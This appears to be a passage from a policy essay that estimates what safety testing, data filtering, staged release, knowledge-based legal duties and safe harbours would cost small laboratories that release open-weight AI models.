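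Open and closed developers can both test their models before release, but tests of an open model have to cover what it can do without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release, though Thinking Machines has since done the same. If the law required every developer to test, careful developers would not be at a disadvantage for doing so.

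Data filtering has the clearest published cost of the precautions. In the 2025 experiment on biological threats, it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A small laboratory that trains a model with 10^24 operations spends about $1.4 million on computing at $2 a chip-hour, so filtering at the same share of computing would cost less than $14,000, plus staff time. The larger financial risk is that the laboratory may discover only after training that the filter did not work, and might then have to pay for the whole run again.

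Thinking Machines does not say what its four outside testers cost. A $200,000 evaluation would add 14% to the small laboratory's computing bill but only about 0.1% to that of a company training with 10^26 operations. Tse and colleagues would reduce this disparity by matching the tests to the model's capability. Models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, those at the same level would get standard tests, and those well behind would need only a simplified evaluation.

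Some developers release open-weight models in stages. Z.ai let selected security organisations examine GLM-5.3 first, then offered it more widely and through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after opening its API. Each stage gives defenders time to fix weaknesses and lets the developer see how people misuse the model while there is still time to respond.

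A small laboratory may have no servers for such a stage, but it could rent eight data-centre chips, enough to run one copy of a large model. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $11,500 a month, and customers might cover some of that. The bigger problem is that an unknown laboratory may attract too few users to learn much from the stage. Thinking Machines also does not say what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. Without such a standard, a law that required staging could become a formality or delay release indefinitely.

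Slater argues that the law should give people only duties that fit what they actually know and control. A developer would have to test and document its own model and respond to problems it learns about, but would not have to monitor strangers' computers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach to software security. It largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and gives lighter duties to some organisations that maintain open-source projects.

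This design would probably cost small laboratories the least, since many already do part of the work. Chae and colleagues found safety-related information in the documentation of 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, although much of it was vague. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. The main weakness is that a duty based on knowledge can give developers a reason not to look for problems, so developers of the most capable models would need a separate duty to test.

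A safe harbour, such as a liability shield, protects developers who meet certain conditions, for example by passing an independent evaluation. The Manhattan Institute proposes offering antitrust protection in exchange for regular open releases. This might suit a large company, but a small laboratory has little use for antitrust protection and may not be able to afford releases on a fixed schedule.

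Small laboratories would gain more from protection against lawsuits, provided they could afford the evaluation required to qualify for it. If only large companies can pay for a certificate, the safe harbour gives them another advantage. A government could prevent this by offering free tests to small developers whose models are strong enough to need them. The British and American institutes have already run similar tests on Kimi K3.
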